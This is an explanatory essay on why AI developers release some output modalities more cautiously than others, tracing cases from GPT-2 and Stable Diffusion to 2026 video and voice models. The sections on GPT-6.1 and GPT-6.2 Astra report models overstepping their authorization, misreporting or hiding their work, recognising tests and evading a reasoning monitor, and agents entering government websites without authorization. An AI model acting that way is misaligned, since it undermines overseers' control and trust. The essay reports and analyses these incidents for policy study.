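# Should AI developers be more cautious about releasing some output modalities than others?

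## What output modality and release caution mean

Generative AI models produce writing, pictures, video, speech, sound effects and music. The companies and research groups that build these models decide who may use each one, how they can access it and within what limits, and they have not treated every kind of output alike. In May 2026, for example, Google launched Gemini Omni, a video model that lets people alter footage by typing instructions. The company held back editing speech in those clips because, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, it was still working out how to offer that responsibly. Observers disagree about the reasons for such differences. Altered speech may be more dangerous than altered pictures, or it may only be more likely to get a company sued.

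An *output modality* is the form of what a model produces. Six matter here: text (which includes computer code), still images, video, speech, other sound, and music. Large developers often offer them as separate products. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page lists Nano Banana for images, Veo for video, Gemini Audio for speech, and Lyria for music. *Release* means giving people outside the developer access to a model, whether through a closed trial with a few testers or as a file that anyone can download.

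### Where one modality ends and another begins

*Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) distinguishes between several technologies that are all called "AI voices". Ordinary text-to-speech reads written words aloud in a generic voice that the developer fixed in training. One part of the system works out pronunciation, rhythm and emphasis, an acoustic model predicts the features of the sound, and a vocoder turns those features into a sound wave. Voice cloning also takes a recording of a particular person and speaks the written words in that person's voice. Voice conversion takes a recording of one speaker and produces the same words in someone else's voice.

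The main consideration in a release decision is whether the developer or the user chooses the voice. The developer chooses when it offers only preset voices, but cloning lets users supply any recording they can find.

Music differs from other sound mainly in ownership. Nobody owns the sound of rain or a slammed door, though somebody may own a recording of it. A song usually has a composer, a performer and a record company, and each may hold rights in it. The categories still overlap, since singing is both music and somebody's voice, and a video's soundtrack can contain speech, music and noise.

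### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places generative systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 on a six-level scale of access. The table below has five rows because it merges use through a website with use through an API (an application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model). "Hosted access" here covers both, since in each case the model stays on servers that the developer controls.

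| Level | What outsiders get | Can the developer filter? | Can it log use? | Can it withdraw the model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a few chosen samples | No outside use to filter | No outside use to log | Nothing to withdraw |
| Staged | A smaller model or a smaller circle of users first, more later | Depends on the form of each stage | Depends on the form of each stage | It can stop before the next stage |
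| Hosted | Outputs, through a website or API | Yes, both requests and outputs | Yes, account by account | Yes, at any time |
| Downloadable | The trained model itself | Only with filters that users leave in place | Not on users' own machines | No |
| Fully open | The model, its training data, code and documentation | Only with filters that users leave in place | Not on users' own machines | No, and others can try to rebuild it |

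A staged release moves a model along the scale in steps. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. The method fails if the model leaks between stages. In 2022, Stability AI began by hosting its image model, Stable Diffusion, which leaked twelve days later.

Hosted access gives a developer the most control over a model that the public can use. The developer can refuse requests, check outputs before users see them, cap how much each user generates, and close accounts. None of these controls is fully reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) notes tests in which skilled attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. Filters also depend on someone's judgement about what is harmful. Solaiman recounts that Stable Diffusion's filter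 mostly blocked sexual images and let violence and gore through.

Caution can therefore mean delaying a release, limiting access to invited users, filtering outputs, leaving out a feature, or never releasing the model itself. All of these have drawbacks. Closed models give outside researchers less to inspect and a few rich companies more power. Some users also lose a tool they badly need. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) mentions patients who have lost their voices to disease and whom voice cloning can help.

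The sharpest break on the scale comes when a model becomes downloadable. A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves, and an *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says such a model has "no undo button". The developer can take the file off its own site and ask other sites to do the same. But *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who already have copies can keep sharing them directly. The developer also does not see what those people generate.

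The safeguards are no more durable. A user can delete a filter, or *fine-tune* the model (train it a little further on new examples) until it stops refusing. Licences may forbid misuse but are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models despite an explicit ban.

Withholding a model delays public access to its capabilities, perhaps only briefly. Bengio estimated that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year. That estimate is for general-purpose models, and the gap may well be different for voice or music models.

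### Three kinds of harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, sorts the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A slightly different division, into misuse, deception and disruption, helps when comparing modalities.

Misuse is harm that a user causes deliberately. For example, someone might use an image model to turn photographs of a classmate into non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. The classmate suffers even if every viewer knows the images are fake.

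In deception, generated content does harm because an audience believes it is real. Hutiri and colleagues describe "swatting" calls in the United States, in which anonymous callers used synthetic voices to report bogus bomb threats and got police to close schools and hospitals. Such calls can be made with a generic voice, so a ban on voice cloning would not prevent them. Deception can also happen without malice. A deepfake (generated or altered media that falsely shows a real person, object or event as authentic) may begin as a joke and fool people once it circulates without its caption.

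Disruption can occur even when no one acts maliciously or is deceived. If advertisers switch to generated background music, lawfully and with honest labels, composers still lose the commissions. Public trust can similarly erode if people who know that convincing fakes exist begin to doubt genuine recordings.

Many cases belong under two of these headings. A swatting call, for example, is both misuse and deception. The division is still useful because the evidence for each heading comes from different sources. Police and victims' groups record misuse, experimenters measure whether people can spot a fake, and economists count lost commissions. There is no common unit for comparing these results.

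### Marginal risk and uplift

People made fake nudes with Photoshop long before image models existed, so a count of fake nudes made with AI does not show how much harm AI has added. The relevant measure for a release is its *marginal risk*, the harm it adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Kapoor and colleagues divide the estimate into six steps: identify the threat and who poses it, establish how much of the harm occurs already, list the existing defences, look for evidence that the model adds to the harm, assess how easily defences could adapt, and state the assumptions. They checked seven published studies of the misuse of open models against these steps and found six incomplete.

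Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for intimate imagery. Older tools had already done great damage (a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualized images of women), but fine-tuned image models could depict specific people, required little skill and ran on a laptop or phone.

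These verdicts date from February 2024, and the one on software is now outdated. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. Marginal risk depends on the baseline as well as the date. An open-weight image model appears to add more risk when compared with a well-filtered hosted model than when compared with the fake-nude apps already in circulation.

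*Uplift* is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. The natural test compares a group that has the model and the internet with a group that has only the internet. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

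A model can provide high uplift but add little marginal risk, or the reverse. It might make a swindler much better at writing fraudulent emails but add little harm, if spam filters stop those emails regardless of who wrote them. But an app that saves each user only an hour of photo editing can do great damage once thousands of teenagers have it. The concept of uplift also suits text better than pictures, because instructions for making a toxin cause harm only after someone finds the materials and equipment, whereas a fake nude only has to be shared.

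### Two accounts of why developers hold back

There are two rival explanations for the pattern of releases. On the harm account, developers are most cautious where they expect a release to add the most harm, considering both likelihood and severity. On the legal account, caution follows *legal exposure*, meaning what a developer stands to lose in court or to regulators because of a release. Legislators often forbid things because they are harmful, so the two accounts often imply the same level of caution, and only cases where they imply different levels can test one against the other.

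The harm and legal accounts differ most in what they predict for a music model. Generated songs seldom defraud or endanger anyone. Unless a developer weighs musicians' lost work as heavily as fraud, the harm account predicts an early and wide release, with few limits beyond those on imitating named singers. The legal account predicts reluctance, because record companies are few and well funded, and they can play a judge the original recording next to the output. A developer that feared them would delay release, license its training music, or filter strictly for *memorization*, the reproduction of pieces of training data in a model's output.

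The harm and legal accounts both predict caution about releasing a voice cloner, but they differ on whom developers will protect. A swindler who wants money from a family needs a relative's voice, so the harm account predicts that developers will protect private individuals by requiring proof of consent or offering only preset voices, and by withholding the weights. Lawsuits are more likely to come from actors and singers, since a defrauded family would first have to find the swindler and might struggle to hold the developer liable. The legal account therefore predicts that developers will block famous voices and do fairly little for everyone else.

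The timing of an image editor's restrictions can help show whether its developer is responding to harm or to legal exposure. If developers are responding to harm, we would expect them to refuse to undress or sexualize real people from the first day, whatever the law says, and to be relaxed about imitations of a painter's style. If they are responding to legal exposure, we would expect them to restrict film characters, trademarks and celebrities' faces early, and to tighten their rules on intimate imagery when a statute takes effect or a regulator contacts them. Both accounts predict a flat ban on sexual images of children, so such a ban is not evidence for either.

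Under the harm account, a developer would open an ordinary chatbot to almost everyone and become stricter as the model became more capable. It might set a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which it says it will require stronger safeguards. Under the legal account, the developer would focus on memorized books and news articles, libel, and users who come to harm after a conversation. It would spend little on preventing attacks with biological weapons, because nobody can sue over an attack that has not happened, and the damages after one might exceed anything the company could pay. These differences are becoming a weaker test of the two accounts, however. Bengio and colleagues observe that a few jurisdictions have begun to write some voluntary safety practices into law, which gives developers a legal motive to follow them too.

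Some limits have nothing to do with either account. Gemini Omni launched with clips of at most ten seconds, which The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) attributed to a deployment choice rather than a limit in the model. By November, Nangia (2026) had announced 15-second clips at a 30% lower price in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*. Computing cost seems at least as likely as caution to explain the original cap. Companies' stated reasons also call for some skepticism, since a firm that fears a lawsuit has reason not to say so publicly.

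It is also possible that each account is right about a different modality. Developers often publish a *system card* with a model, which reports its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives both kinds of reason. It cites the danger of fraud and false information as the reason for preset voices, and it lists the blocking of music under copyrighted content.

### When one model produces several modalities

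Some models produce more than one kind of output, which complicates the question. GPT-4o handled text, images and sound in a single neural network. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists fifteen models from 2024 to 2026 that take in and produce more than one modality, several of them covering text, images and sound.

A developer that hosts such a model can still treat its outputs differently, as Google did with speech editing in Omni, but it needs different safeguards for each. OpenAI found that GPT-4o's training to refuse harmful requests carried over well from text to speech. The model avoided unsafe answers in 95% of text tests and 93% of the same tests in audio. OpenAI also ran its usual text filter over transcripts of the conversation. Transcripts don't show whose voice the model used, so OpenAI built a separate detector that cut the audio off if the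 voice strayed from the approved one.

Once the weights are open, the developer has no such place to intervene. To publish a model like this without voice output, the developer would have to remove the ability from the weights beforehand and hope that nobody could train it back in.

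## Reasons developers gave for text, image and video models

### GPT-2 and the fear of fake news

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it had to decide whether to publish weights that it could not later recall. The model could continue a few sentences of English for several paragraphs in a matching style. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI said that it would publish a small version and withhold the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

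The evidence was mainly writing samples, the most famous being a mock news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The samples showed that GPT-2 wrote fluently, but OpenAI had not yet published a test of whether readers believed such text, or an estimate of how much the model would save a propagandist who could already hire writers.

OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2, with sizes measured in parameters (roughly, the number of weights): 124 million in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Most of the measurement dates from the months between releases, when outside researchers had the larger versions. OpenAI reported in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) that people in a Cornell University survey found text from the full model slightly more credible than text from the 774-million-parameter version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute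 showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write their propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too little to rely on alone.

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because only selected researchers had its full model before November. For nine months, OpenAI was mostly watching what the public did with weaker ones. GPT-2 may also never have been much use to propagandists at any size. The delay was effectively shorter than nine months, because in August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a copy of the full model that they had trained themselves. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000.

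In June 2020, OpenAI switched from downloads to API-only access for GPT-3. *OpenAI API* (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for the company's research, the model was too large for most people to run, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it. Restricting access served both caution and OpenAI's commercial interests, so it is harder to tell whether caution motivated the decision. Solaiman found that after GPT-2, language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to stay open, while large companies usually closed the more powerful ones. Solaiman notes that bigger models may need more safeguards, but the companies able to build them also have products to protect.

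OpenAI did not offer another downloadable language model until 2025, and it postponed that one too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," in a post reported in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. He asked for time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Unlike in February 2019, OpenAI then tested for the harm it feared before releasing anything. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model for biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and concluded that it still fell short of OpenAI's "High" threshold in both. OpenAI released the weights that August.

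### Mythos, Fable and Astra: the fear of hacking

By 2026, the developers of the strongest language models were restricting them because of risks such as hacking, which had little to do with fake news. In April, Anthropic limited its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. Under a program called Project Glasswing, these organizations were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The argument for this arrangement is that attackers and defenders can use the same skill, so defenders benefit from getting it first.

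Outsiders could check part of Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much the model helped in practice with finding them.

The restriction on this level of ability lasted about two months. On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. In effect, it now restricted how people could use such models instead of who could use them. This kind of safeguard works only on a hosted model.

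OpenAI took a similar course with its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, it said that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By the launch on September 3, OpenAI had decided that Astra reached the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at that level, given the right tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, with no need for human direction at every stage.

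OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, but in stages. Organizations in its Daybreak Access program got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to get it within days, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The head start was meant to let businesses deal with their vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to a smaller group of testers. Google also reserves its most capable hacking model for vetted defenders, according to Futurum Group's analyst report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. The report concludes that what businesses can buy off the shelf is a step behind what all three companies have.

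At each stage of these 2026 releases, OpenAI gave more people access to a service it could still monitor and switch off, whereas at each stage of GPT-2's release in 2019 it published a larger model file that it could no longer control.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the fear of disobedience

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model itself might do. The model was due to reach ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in October 2026. On September 28, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, announced that it "didn't quite meet the bar". It had trouble staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

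In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026), Jain said the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, meaning how closely it keeps to what people want. Jain said it also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds from the same interview that the model tried to hide what it had and had not done.

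These faults may have come from an ability OpenAI wanted. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorized behaviour. An assistant is more useful if it doesn't give up at the first obstacle, but one that never gives up may bypass a restriction and then leave that out of its account of the work.

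OpenAI had recent experience of the danger. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. Before that, its agents had acted against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI said retrospective tests showed that its safeguards for public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But as IANS points out, the press reports did not connect GPT-6.1 to the government websites. These events therefore show that the general worry was realistic, but not how dangerous GPT-6.1 was.

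OpenAI explained its reasons more fully than its evidence, saying which way the test results had moved but giving no scores. The Science Media Centre, a British press office that gathers comments from scientists, published several responses in its *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the halt but noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorization. He argued that such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process alone. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and said the information so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

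OpenAI may have had other motives. The announcement came the day before its annual developer conference and a White House meeting with AI executives. Reece, a blogger, presumed that OpenAI had arranged the article to lower expectations for the conference. That would explain the timing of the news better than it explains the decision, since OpenAI gave up an upgrade it had planned to sell.

The best evidence of how strictly OpenAI applied its bar is its next release. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra went to paying users and developers on November 17. According to its system card, reviewed in detail in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, which is close to one of the two faults that had stopped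 GPT-6.1. The fault may have been much milder in the new model, but outsiders cannot tell without GPT-6.1's scores.

The tests may also be getting less reliable. The GPT-6.2 card reports that the model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that if tests become more misleading with each generation, similar scores mean that developers are losing ground. Six days after publishing the earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

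The way a model could cause harm changed between GPT-2 and GPT-6.1. GPT-2 was dangerous only if someone misused it and someone else believed the output. Mythos was dangerous in the hands of a malicious user even if nobody was deceived, since a working attack on a server doesn't have to persuade anyone. GPT-6.1 could cause harm without a malicious user or a deceived reader. All three models produce text, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic feared what that text does when it runs as code or directs a computer. Their caution is therefore little evidence that written language is more or less dangerous than pictures. It would apply equally to a model that took its instructions by voice and reported back in video.

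### Image models in 2022

Developers of image models with roughly similar abilities reached three different answers to the same question within a few months of one another.

In April 2022, OpenAI opened DALL-E 2, which turns a written description into a picture, to a few hundred people through its own website. *DALL·E 2 Preview* (Mishkin, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) lists risks including sexual and violent images, stereotypes, harassment of individuals and disinformation. OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data and tried to stop the model reproducing real people's faces. It also asked early users not to share any realistic pictures of faces.

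The evidence came mostly from invited testers who tried to make the model produce harmful output. They found, for example, that prompts for "lawyer" returned mostly men, but such examples do not show how often ordinary users will cause harm. OpenAI could measure the effects of its own safeguards more precisely. *DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* (2022) reported that filtering out sexual images had slightly worsened gender bias in the remaining data, with "woman" becoming 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent.

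In May, OpenAI reported that preview users had made three million images and that its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those downloaded or shared. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. These numbers are low, but they come from a hand-picked group of users under unusually tight rules, and they exclude any violations the systems missed.

That September, OpenAI began letting people upload and edit pictures with faces, crediting improvements to its safety system. Nine days later it removed the waiting list, and in November, seven months after the preview began, it added API access. Better safeguards may well explain this schedule, but competition may too, because by then anyone could download a rival model.

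In May, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) had described Google's Imagen in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* and announced that Google would release neither the code nor a public demonstration. They cited the risk of misuse, but wrote more about the training data. Part of it came from LAION-400M, a collection of pictures and captions from the web that was known to contain pornography, racist slurs and stereotypes. Their preliminary assessment of Imagen also suggested a bias towards lighter skin and towards Western stereotypes about which jobs men and women do.

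In Google's tests, human raters compared Imagen's pictures with real photographs and preferred Imagen's more often when the images contained no people, which is evidence that the model drew people badly. Google offered no measurement of misuse, the risk it feared most, and summarized its findings on social bias without giving figures. It later opened access to Imagen in small steps, beginning that November with two narrow demonstrations in a test app.

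Stability AI faced much the same problem but published the weights of Stable Diffusion on August 22, 2022, after the brief hosted period and the leak that Solaiman describes. The model was trained on images from another LAION dataset, the kind of data Google gave as a reason for withholding Imagen. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release* (2022), Stability AI acknowledged that the model might reproduce social biases and produce unsafe content, but argued that open safeguards and open discussion would help people deal with these problems. It released the model with a licence that forbade harmful uses and a filter that was on by default.

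This was a prediction about how society would respond, and Stability AI published no test of it. The company could not easily test it after the release either, because it could not see what people made at home. In November it released version 2, with sexual images filtered out of the training data, but this did not affect existing copies of the earlier model. Users complained, and in December a new version relaxed the filter.

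Each of the three approaches had an advantage. OpenAI learned from its users while it could still respond. Google avoided contributing to harm directly, but its restraint did little to protect the public once a comparable model was freely available. Stability AI gave researchers and artists a model they could inspect and alter, but people could also use it to make fake nudes, the use for which Kapoor and colleagues later judged that open models added considerable risk. A developer deciding in May 2022 whether to withhold an image model would have needed to estimate how soon someone else would release one, but none of the three published such an estimate.

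### OpenAI's change of mind about public figures

In March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator, built on GPT-4o, to ChatGPT. DALL-E 3, its 2023 model, was supposed to refuse requests for public figures by name. Under the rules in *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the new generator would instead depict adult public figures unless they opted out. OpenAI did not allow realistic images of public figures who were children, and it kept its bans on sexual, hateful and violent abuse of people's likenesses.

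In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained why OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals towards a narrower focus on preventing real-world harm. Blanket refusals also block satire and teaching, and they require employees to decide who is famous enough to protect. Jang argued that AI company employees should be wary of deciding what others may create, because they are better at imagining what could go wrong than at noticing the worthwhile uses a ban prevents.

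This argument is serious because a refused cartoon of a president doesn't appear in any record of harm, so a developer that counts only bad outputs will tend to refuse too much. OpenAI tried to correct for this by testing both how often its safeguards allowed forbidden images and how often they blocked acceptable ones. The old rule had guarded against deception, but OpenAI published no estimate of how much would follow once people could make realistic pictures of politicians. The opt-out also favours people who know it exists and have staff to arrange it.

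The scale had grown greatly since DALL-E 2. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that more than 130 million people had made over 700 million images in the first week. An error rate that produced a handful of bad pictures in the 2022 preview would have produced a great many in that week. Any developer that relaxed its rules also relied on its remaining filters. Less than a year later, users of xAI's Grok chatbot sexualized photographs of real people, which showed how badly that reliance could go wrong.

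### Video: Sora and after

Google almost immediately applied its reasoning about Imagen to video. Ho, Chan and colleagues (2022) reported in *Imagen Video* that they could filter out much of the explicit and violent material in internal trials, but that stereotypes were harder to detect. Google kept the model and its code private until it could deal with these concerns.

OpenAI released Sora in stages, as it had DALL-E 2, but more slowly. In February 2024 it showed the model, which made clips of up to a minute from a written description, but gave access only to testers and some artists and filmmakers. Paying customers got a faster version on December 9. The harms OpenAI named in the *Sora System Card* (2024) were mainly misuse of people's likenesses, deceptive video, and sexual content, including abuse of children. At launch, only a small group of users could upload pictures or footage of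 people. Testers in nine countries had made more than 15,000 videos while looking for weaknesses, and OpenAI used their findings to adjust its filters.

That card also assessed Sora under OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, which then covered four areas: hacking, weapons, autonomous action and persuasion. OpenAI saw no evidence that Sora posed significant risk in the first three, because a video generator does not operate computers or explain science. It thought persuasion risks were possible, through impersonation or false information. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list, saying it would address it through its usage policies instead. After that, a model that only makes video had no obvious way to reach any of the thresholds that trigger OpenAI's strongest safeguards. This may fairly reflect the difference between a fake video and an attack on a power grid, but it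 also means that OpenAI has no formal threshold at which the harms people most often fear from video would stop a release.

OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates video with matching speech and sound, on September 30, 2025, at first through an invitation-only iPhone app in the United States and Canada. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists the use of people's likenesses without consent and misleading video as new risks. OpenAI blocked uploads of realistic pictures of people and the generation of videos showing public figures. Users could appear in videos only through a feature that had them record themselves and let them choose who could use their likeness.

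The card included more measurement than most image and video releases had. OpenAI tested its filters on prompts meant to produce nudity, violence, self-harm, extremism and political persuasion, and reported that they stopped between about 95% and just under 100% of the forbidden videos, depending on the category. The tests did not measure how convincing the videos were, or what happened when a clip lost its watermark on another site. The block on public figures did not cover the dead. In October, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after complaints from his estate, and it changed its policy on copyrighted characters the same month.

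OpenAI discontinued Sora in 2026. Google's Gemini Omni, one of the leading remaining video models, is a hosted service. Google held back speech editing but published no measurement to support that decision. Limits on hosted services cover only part of the field, because some developers release their models' weights. Tencent released the weights of HunyuanVideo in December 2024, and Alibaba released the weights of Wan 2.1 two months later.

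For most of the image and video models below, the developer's figures measure how well its safeguards worked. Direct tests of the named harm are more common for text models, especially for hacking, where a tester can see whether an attack succeeds.

| Modality | Model and date | Access | Harm named | Evidence cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | GPT-2, 2019 | Downloads, smallest version first | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Samples at first; surveys and detection tests later |
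| Text | Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, 2026 | Selected organizations; then general use of Fable with safeguards | Hacking | Measured hacking ability |
| Text | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Planned release halted | Exceeding authorization, misreporting work | Internal tests, described without scores |
| Image | DALL-E 2, 2022 | Hosted, by invitation | Explicit images, stereotypes, harassment, disinformation | Testers' examples; share of images flagged |
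| Image | Imagen, 2022 | None | Misuse, social bias | No measurement of misuse; preliminary look at bias |
| Image | Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Downloadable | Bias, unsafe content | None measured |
| Image | GPT-4o images, 2025 | Hosted, public figures allowed | Abuse of likenesses, harmful images | Tests of filters and of excessive refusal |
| Video | Sora, 2024 | Testers, then paying users | Misuse of likenesses, deception, sexual content | Testers' videos; tests of filters |
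| Video | Sora 2, 2025 | Hosted, by invitation | Likeness without consent, misleading video | Tests of filters |
| Video | Gemini Omni, 2026 | Hosted, without speech editing | No specific harm | None measured |

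## Reasons developers gave for voice, sound and music models

### How often audio researchers mention harm

Most research papers on audio models do not discuss harm, so they give no argument for caution. For *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models*, Barnett (2023) screened 884 papers from two databases, covering the five years to February 2023, and analysed 171 of them. Researchers mentioned some benefit to society in 112 papers and a possible harm in only 16, mostly in three sentences or fewer.

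Two of the 16 teams withheld their work because others might misuse it. Sungwon Kim and colleagues built Guided-TTS 2, a speech model that could imitate a person from ten seconds of audio. Anyone can find that much audio of a celebrity on YouTube. The team kept the code private but expected people to misuse this kind of technology anyway. The other team built MusicLM, a Google model that turns written descriptions into music, and was worried about copying.

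Researchers raised harms about equally often in speech papers (10 of 103) and music papers (8 of 77), but the harms differed. Speech researchers wrote mostly about fraud and impersonation. Music researchers worried most often that the models would stifle creativity (four papers), and they mentioned copyright infringement in only two papers. Companies that restricted their music models, by contrast, have mostly cited ownership.

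The true share of papers that mention harm is probably a little higher than Barnett's 9%. Barnett read papers and their appendices, but not the web pages that companies published alongside them. The paper on OpenAI's music model Jukebox therefore counts as not mentioning harm, although OpenAI said in its announcement that it was studying intellectual property. The list of 16 also leaves out Microsoft's speech model VALL-E, whose January 2023 paper included a short statement of risks.

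### VALL-E and Voicebox

Before VALL-E, systems that copied a new speaker's voice usually needed clean studio recordings or extra training, and the likeness was often poor. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) described VALL-E in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*. It uses a codec (a network that compresses sound) to turn each 1/75 of a second of audio into eight code numbers. VALL-E learned to predict these numbers much as a language model predicts the next word, using 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 people. Given a script and three seconds of someone's voice, it generates codes for the script in that voice, and the codec turns them into sound.

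VALL-E also preserved the speaker's emotion and the echo of the room. A clone made from an angry voicemail would probably sound like another angry voicemail. This is useful for dubbing films, but also for impersonating someone to deceive their relatives.

Microsoft warned on its project page, *VALL-E Family*, that the model could be used to fool systems that identify people by voice or to impersonate a particular speaker. It said that its experiments assumed the speaker had consented, and that a version for real-world use should include a way to confirm consent and a detector for the model's output. Microsoft did not say there that it was withholding VALL-E, but SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that it had done so over possible misuse, and researchers at Meta had to leave the model out of a listening test because they could not get it. Microsoft was more direct about the successor, VALL-E 2,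 calling it "purely a research project" that it had no plans to open to the public. The paper *VALL-E 2* (2024) had reported speech on a par with human recordings and repeated the call for a consent check.

In June 2023, Meta AI kept the Voicebox model and code private, citing "the potential risks of misuse" in *Introducing Voicebox* (2023). Meta had trained the model to predict a hidden stretch of a recording from the transcript and the speech on either side. As a result, Voicebox could copy a voice from two seconds of audio and replace a few words in the middle of a real recording.

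Replacing words may be the more dangerous of the two abilities. When a forger changes one word of a genuine interview, the rest of the recording is still authentic, including the background noise and the speaker's rhythm. Fear of such forgeries may be why Google left speech editing out of Gemini Omni three years later.

Meta had good evidence that Voicebox worked. In *Voicebox* (2023), its researchers asked listeners to rate how closely two clips matched in voice, from 1 to 5. Voicebox scored 3.71, compared with 3.19 for YourTTS, an older open system, and 4.01 for real recordings of the same person. Voicebox's main network had only 330 million parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary computer. These results make impersonation seem more plausible, but they do not show how many people would attempt it, or how many would succeed with Voicebox but not with YourTTS.

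Meta also built what it called a highly effective classifier for telling Voicebox's output from real speech. A newsroom could use such a tool to check a suspicious recording, but it would do little for someone who answers the phone and hears an imitation of a grandchild's voice asking for money.

### Voice Engine and preset voices

OpenAI built its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, in late 2022 and used it in products for months before publicly describing what it could do. The model powered ChatGPT's voice feature from September 2023 and a text-to-speech service for developers from that November. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), each of the service's six preset voices came from a 15-second recording by a professional actor. The same model can copy a new voice without further training, but OpenAI sold access only to the preset voices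 and withheld the option for customers to supply their own recordings.

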